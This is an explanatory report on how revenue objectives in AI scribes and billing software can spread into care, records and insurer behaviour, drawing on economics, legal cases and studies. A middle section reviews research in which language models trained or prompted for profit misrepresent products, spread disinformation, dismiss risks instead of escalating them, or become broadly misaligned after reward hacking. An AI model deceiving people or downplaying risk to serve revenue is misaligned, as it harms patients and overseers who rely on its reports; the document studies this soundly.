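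In writing about AI, bias usually means that a system works worse for one group of patients. It often comes from unrepresentative training data and can affect a tool with no financial objective. A revenue objective may affect every group equally, but it can also create bias, for example if the software issues prompts mainly for patients whose insurers pay more for additional diagnoses.

A billing objective can spread beyond billing without fraud, which requires a knowingly false claim. A hospital could bill correctly for every diagnosis even if payment determined which problems its physicians looked at.

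A billing objective can spread beyond billing without causing harm. A woman who gets an overdue mammogram because the clinic can bill for it may be better off. The risk is in what the objective leaves out, such as a test that matters more to her but that another organization would provide and bill for.

### The routes out of the billing office

A billing objective can affect patients most directly through a higher bill for the same care. Neprash gives the example of a scribe that turns a preventive visit into a problem-based one, which the patient discovers when the bill arrives. *What did billing software do to coding before generative AI?* and *Have AI scribes and coding tools raised billing, and are the added codes true?* cover the evidence.

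A billing objective can also affect what a clinician asks or orders during the visit. A prompt that appears before the clinician signs the note can lead to another question, a test, a referral or a new diagnosis. Even without prompts, a clinician who knows which details raise the visit level may spend more of the visit collecting them. *Has software built to raise revenue changed what clinicians do?* covers these effects.

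Insurers respond to higher bills with audits, downcoding and lower rates, which can also affect clinics that never used the software. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters may miss the temporary gain and still face the lower rates that follow. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which mainly concerns financial markets, draws a parallel with provider and insurer software that push bills in opposite directions.

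The paper's argument depends on errors being correlated. If each hospital's coding errors have variance σ² and any two hospitals' errors have correlation ρ, the average error across n hospitals has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 100 hospitals, that is 1% of σ² if the errors are uncorrelated and about 31% if the correlation is 0.3, in which case adding more hospitals hardly reduces it. Hospitals that use the same scribe could therefore push bills up together, and insurers could respond by denying more claims together. The health care example is an analogy that the paper does not test. *How do insurers' claims tools change the care patients get?* looks at actual claims tools.

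Lastly, a billing objective can spread when the record is reused. A diagnosis that someone added for payment stays in the chart, where the next clinician, a researcher or another program may use it as a medical fact. Someone reading the chart usually cannot tell that a billing prompt led to the diagnosis. *What happens when codes written for payment are reused as medical facts?* discusses this reuse.

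### How sure must the software be?

How far a tool leans towards revenue depends partly on how sure it must be before it suggests a code. Suppose that a paid code brings in G dollars, a rejected code costs L dollars, and the software estimates the probability p that the code is correct. If insurers pay every correct code and reject every wrong one, the expected gain from suggesting the code is

pG − (1 − p)L.

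This is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L), so that fraction is the cutoff for a tool that maximizes revenue.

With G at $1,000 and L at $250, the cutoff is 20%. If the code has a 30% chance of being correct on each of 100 charts, suggesting it every time earns $30,000 from the 30 correct codes and loses $17,500 on the 70 wrong ones. The tool meets its objective by making a $12,500 profit, even though 70% of its suggestions are wrong.

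If L rises to $4,000, the cutoff becomes 80%. The tool then leaves out a diagnosis that is 70% likely to be correct, because 100 such suggestions would lose $50,000 on average. Heavy penalties can therefore replace upcoding with undercoding, and neither cutoff depends on what the patient needs.

The rule also works for messages to physicians, where a wrong guess costs very little. All the amounts in the table are invented, including the small ones in the last two rows.

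| What the tool might suggest | Gain if correct (G) | Loss if wrong (L) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code, with a small loss if rejected | $1,000 | $250 | 20% |
| A code, with a large loss if rejected | $1,000 | $4,000 | 80% |
| A message about a diagnosis that raises payment | $1,000 | $5 of the physician's time | 0.5% |
| A message about a diagnosis that adds no payment | $0 | $5 of the physician's time | 100% |

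A revenue-maximizing tool would ask about a diagnosis that adds payment even if the chance that the patient had it were only one in 200, but it would never ask about one that adds no payment. Reviewing the tool's messages would not reveal this omission.

Real insurers do not catch every wrong code. Suppose they catch one in five, and each one they catch costs the hospital $4,000. Out of 100 wrong codes, the 80 that get through earn $80,000 and the 20 that insurers reject cost $80,000, so the hospital breaks even on codes that are certain to be wrong. Billing them knowingly would be fraud, but a vendor that tuned its software only on payment results could drift toward billing them without anyone deciding to.

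The calculation also leaves out harm to patients. If it included $750 of needless testing and worry for every wrong code, in addition to the $250 loss, the first cutoff would rise from 20% to 50%. A vendor could arrive at the 20% cutoff without writing down any of these formulas, by trying several confidence settings and keeping the one that earns the most.

### Why rewarding one task can damage another

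The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard theory of this problem in 1991. In their multitask model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. The employer pays a wage that rises with the measured results. For each task i, the worker increases effort tᵢ until the reward for a little more equals its cost:

αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ

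Here αᵢ is the reward per unit of effort on that task and C is the total cost of the worker's effort.

If effort on a measured task makes effort on an unmeasured one harder, a larger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary with no reward for results. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers by test scores, which may lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

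A clinic can measure its billing to the dollar but has no comparable measure of whether a physician listened well. In a ten-minute visit, a minute spent answering a billing prompt leaves less time for everything else. Software adds to this imbalance because it can check a chart for hundreds of billable conditions with little effort, while the clinician's attention remains limited.

In the model, a scribe could also improve care, because when two tasks support each other, rewarding one can increase effort on both. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility that more complete records will prompt earlier treatment of chronic illness. A scribe may also save the clinician more time than its prompts take up. Dai and colleagues also point out that payment systems distorted clinical priorities long before AI, so the fair comparison is with a clinic that has no AI scribe but works under the same payment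 rules.

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in a 1975 work on monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Recorded diagnoses predict a patient's future costs partly because clinicians tend to record what they treat. If health plans search old charts for diagnoses they can be paid for, the records will include more conditions that nobody is treating, and the government will be less able to predict costs from each diagnosis.

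*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) shows both effects in a simulation that varies how strongly providers respond to profit and to quality scores. Strong profit pressure led providers to upcode and to turn away sicker patients. Audits shifted some of the pressure from billing to patient selection, much as the multitask model predicts. When providers' responses to profit and quality were balanced, the visible scores improved but sicker patients waited longer.

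In that balanced setting, the correlation between the quality score and patients' true health was already −0.447 with no bonus money, and it fell to −0.839 at the largest bonus. These numbers depend on how the designers built the simulation, so they are weak evidence of the size of any effect in real hospitals. But they show why auditors who checked only the codes could report success while patients lost access.

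### Can the objective spread inside the model?

In the examples described so far, the objective spreads through people, payments and records, which can happen even if the model only estimates probabilities well. Training a model for commercial success, or simply telling it to pursue profit, may also change how it behaves more generally.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the winning version. Another, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems.

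The table gives the share of messages with a problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% |
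| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Most problems became more common even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. But most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama misrepresented the product in about one more sales pitch in every 310, and its social media posts became more accurate.

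The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

### What happens when the instruction mentions profit

A vendor or hospital could more easily put the objective in the prompt. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight models the role of a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each model received a report with an ambiguous warning sign, such as accidents that doubled each quarter while an internal expert offered reassurance. Some prompts added that the main objective was to maximize profitability, while also warning against needless escalation and missed risks.

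Across 3,600 trials, the profit instruction increased the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to tell the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but with the instruction they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it.

The shift varied widely around the average. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely shifted. In a small follow-up, giving o4-mini more time to reason cut its shift from about 20 points to 3. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

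It is also uncertain how much of the effect is specific to profit. In a further test with four models, "maximize efficiency" shifted answers by 9.7 points, "sound business judgment" by 7.2 and "reasonable diligence" by 6.1, though the last result fell just short of statistical significance. A safety objective produced almost no shift. In So's interpretation, the first three objectives serve profit, but the results could also mean that many kinds of business language make a model less likely to raise an alarm.

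Among published tests, a healthcare version of the experiment comes closest to testing a billing tool. The share of dismissive answers rose from 52.5% to 58.3%, about seven more out of 120, which could easily be chance. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether telling a scribe or coding model to maximize reimbursement changes its notes.

Other experiments give reason to doubt that financial pressure reliably corrupts a model. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), AI agents doing audit work almost never moved towards the figure the client wanted, and eight of nine models escalated the matter when the client hinted at a job. Professional rules explicitly address both situations. The models' behavior varied where the rules left more to judgment, such as when a partner in the firm challenged the estimate.

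*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable rise in misaligned messages among trading agents whose revenue was falling, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out odds less than a third as high or more than twice as high. By contrast, *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found that agents that succeeded at their tasks under pressure often followed the rules much less well. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom tested rule-breaking that comes from incentives alone, with no malicious user or planted instruction. A billing tool with a revenue target falls into this category.

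### Could billing training make a model worse at everything?

One dramatic form of spread is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task causes bad behavior on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code and found concerning behavior unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

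Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both very large. It generally appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task, so stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned. With medical training data, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. They also cite earlier work in which training a model to exploit flaws in its scoring caused broad misalignment without any harmful content. A model rewarded for exploiting an insurer's payment rules would resemble the model in that work more than one trained on insecure code.

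Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some attribute the effect to a misaligned persona already latent in the model, some to the intent that the training data implies, and others to the training process. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of internal directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, which supports the persona account.

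The intent account is most relevant to scribes. In the original *Emergent Misalignment* experiments, the effect disappeared when the user asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. Training a scribe to record true diagnoses that a clinic may legitimately bill resembles that harmless version. Training it on notes that won payment, including some with invented findings, would be more worrying.

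### How far the results carry over to scribes

A vendor could do something fairly close to the sales experiment in billing by collecting the notes that insurers paid at a high level and training its model to write more like them. Unlike the experiment's simulated customers, who saw only the pitch and could not inspect the product, the clinician who reviews the note was in the room with the patient. The insurer is in much the same position as those customers, because it sees the claim and perhaps the note, but not the visit.

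The audit and profit experiments suggest looking for problems in doubtful cases. Visit levels are often doubtful, since Oracle's trained coders disagreed on about half of the visits they both coded. A revenue instruction might not change the level of a clear case like Emily's ear infection but still raise many borderline visits to level 4. The results also differ so much between models that a hospital cannot safely assume its scribe behaves like the average model.

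Emergent misalignment is much less likely in a scribe trained on accurate notes, but a billing objective could spread without it. An honest model with a 20% cutoff would still send the wrong suggestions, and the physician would still read them.

Researchers could directly test whether a billing objective affects more than billing. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) provides most of the design. It trains a small scribe to score well with an automated auditor, then has a stronger model count factual errors, unsupported claims and invented vital signs in the notes. A note with at least three invented vital-sign values counts as a severe fabrication. Replacing the auditor's score with the expected payment would show whether a scribe trained for revenue starts to invent findings. Counting the unpaid conditions it leaves out would show whether it had also become less thorough about things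 that don't affect payment.

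## What did billing software do to coding before generative AI?

Hospitals changed their billing codes in response to prices long before AI scribes were available. Economists have measured that response several times, which gives a baseline for judging what software adds. In three legal cases, none involving generative AI, the U.S. government also blamed false billing partly on a software rule or an algorithm.

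### Codes follow prices

Since 1984, Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed price for each stay according to its diagnosis-related group (DRG). Choosing the DRG can require judgment. For example, hospitals often find it hard to distinguish pneumonia from respiratory infections, a separate category for which Medicare paid about $2,000 more. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) measured how often hospitals put these patients in the most expensive DRG.

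Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. Changes in patients' lung disease are unlikely to have differed this much by hospital ownership. Nonprofit hospitals in markets with many for-profit competitors also upcoded almost as much as their rivals, although the evidence for this is weaker. After 1996, lawsuits and bad publicity reduced upcoding significantly.

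The pneumonia results don't show whether the patients with more expensive codes also received more care. Leemore Dafny tested this using a 1988 Medicare change. Until then, many DRGs came in pairs. Patients who had complications or were at least 70 got the higher-paying code, and younger patients without complications got the lower-paying one. Medicare's analysts found that patients without complications cost about the same to treat at any age, so Medicare dropped the age criterion and recalculated the prices. The average price of the higher-paying code in each pair rose by 11%, and that of the lower-paying code fell by 6%.

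Hospitals' costs had not caused the new prices, so Dafny could treat the price change as an experiment. She used a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, and they moved more patients where the price gap between paired codes had widened more. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of her working paper, puts the extra payment at $330 million to $425 million a year.

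Dafny checked total costs, length of stay, surgeries, days in intensive care and deaths in the hospital, and found little sign that hospitals treated patients with the affected diagnoses more intensively. Hospitals also did not admit more of these patients. They spent the extra money on patients across all diagnoses. The final version, *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2005), reached the same conclusion about care and found the strongest upcoding at for-profit hospitals.

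This is evidence that billing incentives don't always change treatment. But the measures are broad, and hospital claims from the 1980s could not show whether a physician had skipped a question or ordered one more blood test. Few physicians at the time also had software that prompted them about billable diagnoses while they worked.

### Did electronic records raise hospital bills?

When the federal government began paying hospitals to adopt electronic health records, critics worried that the software would make it too easy to add diagnoses or copy text from one patient's chart to another. In 2014, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 393 hospitals that had adopted a basic electronic record between 2008 and 2010 with 782 similar hospitals that had not.

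MDedge's *EHR use hasn't sent Medicare payments soaring* reports that Medicare's payment per stay grew by $849 at hospitals that adopted electronic health records and by $945 at those that didn't. Critics had predicted faster growth at the adopters. The $96 difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.673). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly $450 in either direction, so the study could not exclude a rise of up to about $350 per stay due to the software.

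Their other, more precise measure was the case-mix index, the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients. Healthcare Economist, a health policy blog, reports that the index rose by 0.066 at hospitals that adopted the new software and 0.065 at the others, so recorded severity was rising with or without the software. At Medicare's fiscal 2026 base rate, a rise of 0.065 is worth about $440 per stay, and the difference between the groups is worth about $7.

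Adler-Milstein and Jha suggest that hospitals had already invested so heavily in coding that they had little to gain from electronic records. They acknowledge that the hospitals that adopted them tended to be larger and more sophisticated, and so most likely to have maximized their coding beforehand. A smaller hospital or a physician's office might have had more room to increase its bills.

Leila Agha's *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (2014) covers 2.5 million hospital stays from an earlier period, 1998 to 2005. She found that health information technology was associated with a 1.3% rise in billed charges, a result of borderline statistical significance, and with no savings even five years after adoption. Deaths, readmissions and harmful drug reactions barely changed. Her result does not directly contradict Adler-Milstein and Jha's,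 because charges are a hospital's list prices and Medicare mostly pays by DRG.

### Documentation rules and audits

A better explanation of the mixed results is how much proof Medicare requires. In 2007 it reformed the DRGs, giving many conditions three severity levels and requiring more detailed documentation for the higher ones. In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin examined whether hospitals used high codes more often when the payment gap was larger.

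Before the reform, each one-unit increase in the gap between the high and low DRG weights was associated with a 0.63 percentage point increase in the share of high codes. That effect is modest, because the gap between the lowest and highest heart failure categories is now about 0.72 units, which at the old rate would mean an increase of less than half a percentage point. After the reform, larger gaps were no longer associated with more high codes.

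The three economists suggest that documenting a high code takes hospitals effort, and that electronic records reduced that effort, particularly for patients who did not have surgery. After the reform, hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more high codes for those patients. But after Medicare began penalizing hospitals in 2008 for certain conditions that patients acquired there, the hospitals with electronic records also recorded more of those conditions, which software that served only to raise revenue would have left out.

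Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* Medicare's Recovery Audit Program, in which contractors look for improper payments, began in some places before others. In an early conference version, Atasoy and Pavlou describe using this staggered start to test whether audits changed the link between physician order-entry software and the severity that hospitals reported.

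They found that the software inflated requests for payment and that audits reduced the effect. The C.T. Bauer College of Business, where Pavlou was then dean, estimated the inflated requests at about $1 billion a year. If these findings are right, how a hospital uses coding software depends partly on whether it expects an audit.

Claims data alone cannot show whether the extra codes were false, so *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* (Joiner and Lin, 2025) uses the auditors' findings. Hospitals with electronic records were not noticeably more likely to have received overpayments. In UMass Amherst's account of the research, Lin concludes that the technology helps hospitals collect money they are owed.

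Both conclusions can be true, because Joiner and Lin's data come from a period when audits were running, and Ganju and colleagues found that audits restrained the software's effect. Audits can still miss errors, because auditors compare the code with the record. If software has shaped the record as well, the two may agree even when both are wrong.

### Private Medicare plans

Hospitals can raise a DRG only for patients they have admitted, while Medicare Advantage plans can gain from a diagnosis in any member's chart. Comparing plan members' risk scores with those of people in traditional Medicare could give a misleading measure of how intensely the plans code, because the people who choose the plans may be healthier or sicker to begin with.

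In *Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton separated differences in coding from differences in health by studying the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever kind of coverage they had. When residents move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the county still contains the same people, so its average score should stay the same unless the plans record diagnoses differently.

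Suppose plans score the same person 10% higher than traditional Medicare does, and the average score in traditional Medicare is 1.00. If 20% of the county's residents are in plans, the county's average is 1.02. If that share grows to 40%, the average rises to 1.04, although nobody has become sicker.

Using real changes of this kind, Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans generated risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. Coding was more intense where insurers and physicians were more closely integrated. An insurer has more control over what physicians record when it employs them than when it only contracts with them.

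For 2025, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimated that coding intensity added about 10%, or $40 billion, to what Medicare paid the plans, even after an across-the-board cut of 5.9% meant to offset it. Its estimate for 2026 is about 4%, or $22 billion. Medicare has now finished phasing in a payment model that drops many of the diagnoses plans had been adding, so changing what Medicare pays for a code appears to have recovered more than auditing has.

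These figures measure coding intensity, which includes correct diagnoses that physicians in traditional Medicare had little reason to record. They also do not separate the effect of software from that of other methods, such as sending nurses to members' homes. The audits that might distinguish true codes from false ones have moved slowly. KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* reports that dozens of federal audits found plans had overcharged, but the government did little to recover the money.

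### Who is responsible for a false claim that software made?

Liability under the False Claims Act depends on what people knew when they wrote billing software, bought it or left it running, because the software itself cannot be liable. Ignoring warnings can count as knowledge, and the government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud. The Act also covers anyone who causes another party to submit a false claim, which can include a software vendor.

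The penalties grow quickly with automation. A violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for every false claim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2025) against the wound-care company Vohra puts that penalty at $13,946 to $27,894. If a clinic knowingly billed Emily's ear infection one level too high, Medicare would lose up to $59.79, and the clinic would owe up to $179.37 plus at least $13,946. If its software did the same for 10,000 patients, the minimum penalties would total about $139 million for a loss of less than $600,000. Settlements are usually far below such totals.

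The government alleged in the Vohra case and two others that companies had built or used systems that produced false claims. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

### UCHealth and the vital-signs rule

UCHealth, Colorado's largest medical provider, runs emergency departments across the state. A hospital bills for emergency department use at one of five levels, which should reflect the staff time and other resources the patient needed. The Colorado Sun reports that Medicare paid UCHealth's main hospital $85.89 for the lowest level and $621.39 for the highest, code 99285.

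According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, ten UCHealth hospitals used a rule that automatically billed certain emergency department visits at the top level between November 2017 and March 2021. The rule applied to visits of at least 60 minutes if staff had checked the patient's set of vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, more times than the number of hours the patient had spent in the department.

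Nurses tend to check sicker patients more often, so the number of checks partly reflects severity. The problem is that the software divided this number by time and set the level from the result alone. The patients below are invented, and the table assumes that the software did not round the hours.

| Patient | Time in department | Checks | Top level under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle, checked on arrival and before leaving | 1.5 hours | 2 | Yes |
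| The same ankle on a busier night | 2.5 hours | 2 | No |
| Chest pain, checked every hour | 6 hours | 6 | No |
| Chest pain, with one extra check | 6 hours | 7 | Yes |

Treating the sprained ankle costs less if the patient waits longer, and two routine checks are enough to put any visit between one and two hours at the top level. The patient with chest pain might still reach level 5 on other grounds, but the rule would not distinguish the two cases. All these results would be correct only in the sense that the software had followed its instructions.

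UCHealth had adopted guidelines from the American College of Emergency Physicians for choosing the level. The government alleged that the automatic rule violated those guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024).

The government argued that UCHealth knew about the problem because its own coders had complained many times, patients had complained too, and Medicare's reports had repeatedly listed its hospitals as a "High Outlier" for the top code. UCHealth had answered the patients one by one without changing the rule. The whistleblower, Timothy Sanders, who had worked on patients' billing complaints, alleged that UCHealth would reduce a bill if the patient objected but did not check the rest.

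By the government's account, the rule changed bills but not care, much as Dafny found for hospital stays. The government did not allege that nurses took extra readings to trigger the rule. Some patients evidently noticed the bills, but those who did not complain had no way to know that the price depended on the number of blood-pressure readings.

### Vohra and the missing option

Vohra's physicians treat wounds such as bedsores in nursing homes. They perform debridement, the removal of dead or unhealthy tissue. Medicare pays more for surgical debridement, which goes deeper, than for selective debridement, which mostly leaves healthy tissue alone.

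The government alleged that in late 2014 Vohra tried billing Medicare for selective debridement. Medicare rejected many of those claims because its payment to the nursing home already covered the procedure. In February 2015, the company's founder, Dr. Ameet Vohra, had the selective option removed from its record software. For the next eight years, physicians could choose only "debridement", which the software always billed as surgical, so they could not accurately record the cheaper selective procedure.

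The government also alleged that the software wrote part of the evidence, adding phrases such as "with clean surgical technique" to the procedure note without any such entry from the physician. The software also chose codes based on the wound's full area of dead tissue, as if the physician had removed all of it. Medicare pays a base amount for the first 20 square centimeters removed and more for each additional 20 or part of 20. If a wound had 45 square centimeters of dead tissue and the physician removed 15, the software would bill the base code and two add-ons instead of the base code alone. The government counted more than 170,000 add-on claims.

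This is the most extreme case of the gap in auditing, because an auditor who compared those claims with the notes would have found that they matched. The government also alleged that the software and revenue targets led physicians to perform procedures that patients did not need, an allegation discussed in *Has software built to raise revenue changed what clinicians do?*

After investigators began asking questions, Vohra restored an option for selective debridement in April 2023. To use it, a physician had to choose from a short list of reasons for not performing surgical debridement. The government believed this requirement was meant to keep surgical debridement numbers high.

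### DxID and the predicted diagnoses

DxID was a subsidiary of Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, New York. It searched the charts of Medicare Advantage members for diagnoses that earlier coders had missed and kept up to 20% of the extra revenue. According to the government, its founder, Betsy Gaffney, told potential clients, "we don't get paid until you get paid."

Medicare counts a diagnosis only if the record of a visit that year shows that it mattered to the patient's care. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2021) alleges that DxID also took diagnoses from old records, stray mentions and an algorithm's suggestions. It alleges that DxID then sent physicians forms, up to a year after a visit, inviting them to add the diagnoses to the record. The complaint attributes more than 125,000 submitted codes to this process.

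Some of the suggestions allegedly had little to do with the individual patient. Gaffney favored adding chronic kidney disease to most of the forms because "[p]retty much everyone over age 70 has some level of CKD." Even if that were true of most older people, it would not show that a particular physician had assessed or treated the disease.

DxID's fee gave it a reason to ask anyway, and the plan carried most of the legal risk. If a diagnosis brought the plan an extra $3,600 a year, for example, a 20% share would be worth $720 to DxID, so sending a form could be profitable even when the diagnosis was unlikely.

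According to the government, Group Health Cooperative, a Seattle insurer, used DxID's chart reviews but declined to use the forms because it recognized that they were improper. Teresa Ross, who worked there, filed the original whistleblower suit in 2012. Group Health denied wrongdoing and settled in 2020 for $6.3 million.

### How the three cases ended

The Justice Department announced the settlements in *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*, *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M* and *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*. It said in each announcement that the claims were only allegations and that liability had not been determined.

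| Company | Settlement | Date | Oversight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCHealth | $23 million | November 2024 | No integrity agreement |
| Independent Health and DxID | $34.5 million guaranteed, up to $63.5 million more; Gaffney pays $2 million | December 2024 | Five years, with yearly checks of patients' records |
| Vohra and its owner | $45 million | November 2025 | Five years, with independent review of claims and software |

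UCHealth denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid long and costly litigation. Half of its payment was restitution. According to HHS-OIG's *University of Colorado Health d.b.a. UCHealth*, it also refused to sign an integrity agreement that would have let federal officials supervise its compliance, so they reserved the right to exclude it from federal health programs. The total Independent Health will pay depends partly on its future finances, and neither it nor Gaffney admitted wrongdoing.

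The Vohra agreement is the most relevant to AI tools because it requires outside reviewers to examine the software as well as a sample of claims. A reviewer who saw only the finished notes could easily miss that the software had never shown the physician a particular option.

### What AI could change

Hospitals upcoded pneumonia without AI in the early 1990s, and the UCHealth rule didn't need AI either. The rule was simple enough that investigators could quote it and show where it went wrong. A language model with a slight bias towards higher codes in doubtful cases may have no such rule, and its vendor would have to run the same notes under different settings to detect the bias.

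Language models could also make false records harder to spot. Vohra's software allegedly inserted stock phrases, which investigators could find repeated across charts, but a model can write a different, plausible sentence for every patient. It can do so before the physician signs the note, whereas DxID had to send its forms months later and hope the physician would agree.

Scale could also weaken the safeguard of comparing hospitals with one another. Medicare noticed UCHealth's hospitals because they billed the top code far more often than others did. If most hospitals in the country used the same vendor and their codes rose together, none would stand out. The pneumonia shift took years, but this change could happen fast because a vendor can send a new instruction to all its customers in one update.

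AI could also help the government check claims. Medicare usually pays a physician's claim without looking at the medical record, because it cannot review millions of records by hand. Software could compare far more claims with the records, and Ganju and colleagues' results suggest that hospitals would respond to the checking. It would still miss false statements that appear in both the claim and the record.

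The rise in billing will also depend on how much is left to gain. If Adler-Milstein and Jha are right, hospitals had already collected most of what better documentation could bring them before they bought electronic records. Physicians' offices had spent less on coding, and many of their visits, which ambient scribes now write up, could plausibly be billed at either of two levels.

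## Have AI scribes and coding tools raised billing, and are the added codes true?

AI scribes have probably raised billing for office visits slightly. The accuracy of the added codes is less clear because researchers have mostly studied the bills rather than the conversations behind them. Insurers report a much larger rise for hospital stays. One audit found that most of the codes it checked did not meet clinical criteria, but apparently nobody has traced those codes to a particular AI tool.

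### What happened when physicians got scribes

Visit levels were already rising before scribes arrived, so a before-and-after comparison is not enough. Three studies use a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much billing changed among physicians who got a scribe and subtracts the change over the same months among physicians who did not. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new billing rule.

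Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75), which UCSF reports as a 5.8% increase. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the increase is worth $3,044 a year per physician, which would not cover a scribe subscription of $300 to $500 a month.

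Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, or 2.8%, and billed 0.04 more units per visit. Those percentages imply that a typical physician billed about 31 units over 29 visits a week, so the extra patients would add roughly 0.9 units and the higher billing per visit roughly 1.1. About half of the 1.81-unit gain therefore seems to come from billing more for each visit, though the two amounts don't add up exactly to 1.81, partly because the per-visit estimate leaves out some visits.

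Insurers denied the same share of claims from both groups. This is only mildly reassuring, because insurers can check a claim against the note but not against the visit, and a claim they pay at a lower level may not count as a denial.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, including 1,809 who adopted an AI scribe. Adopters saw 0.49 (1.7%) more patients a week and spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saw 1.02 more patients a week, but only about a third of adopters used it that much. UCSF was one of the five systems, so these findings are only partly independent of the UCSF study.

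Rotenstein and colleagues also estimated that each adopter brought in $167 more a month from visits at 2025 Medicare prices. They say this could reflect extra visits, higher visit levels, or both. Two extra visits a month at level 3 would bring in nearly $200, so the extra visits alone could explain the increase. But most of the study's models hold the number of visits constant. If the revenue model does too, the increase must come from higher visit levels.

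At UCSF and most of the five systems, physicians chose whether to have a scribe. Those who signed up may already have been planning to see more patients or take more care over coding. Billing by the two UCSF groups moved in parallel before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, had a better source of variation because the academic health network they studied introduced the Abridge scribe in stages, without telling its physicians in advance when they would get it. The study covered 1,868 physicians. Once eligible, they saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits a month at level 4 or 5. Their output rose by about 35 work relative value units a month, which measure the clinician's own work.

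The paper, presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in July, describes this as a 21% gain. But the average before the scribe was 226.8 units, and a gain of 35 units is 15% of that. The reported changes in visits also explain only part of the gain. A level 3 visit by a returning patient carries 1.30 work units, and a level 5 visit carries 2.80. Even if six extra visits were split evenly between levels 3 and 5, they would add about 12 units. The other 23 would have to come from something else, such as procedures or existing level 4 visits that became level 5.

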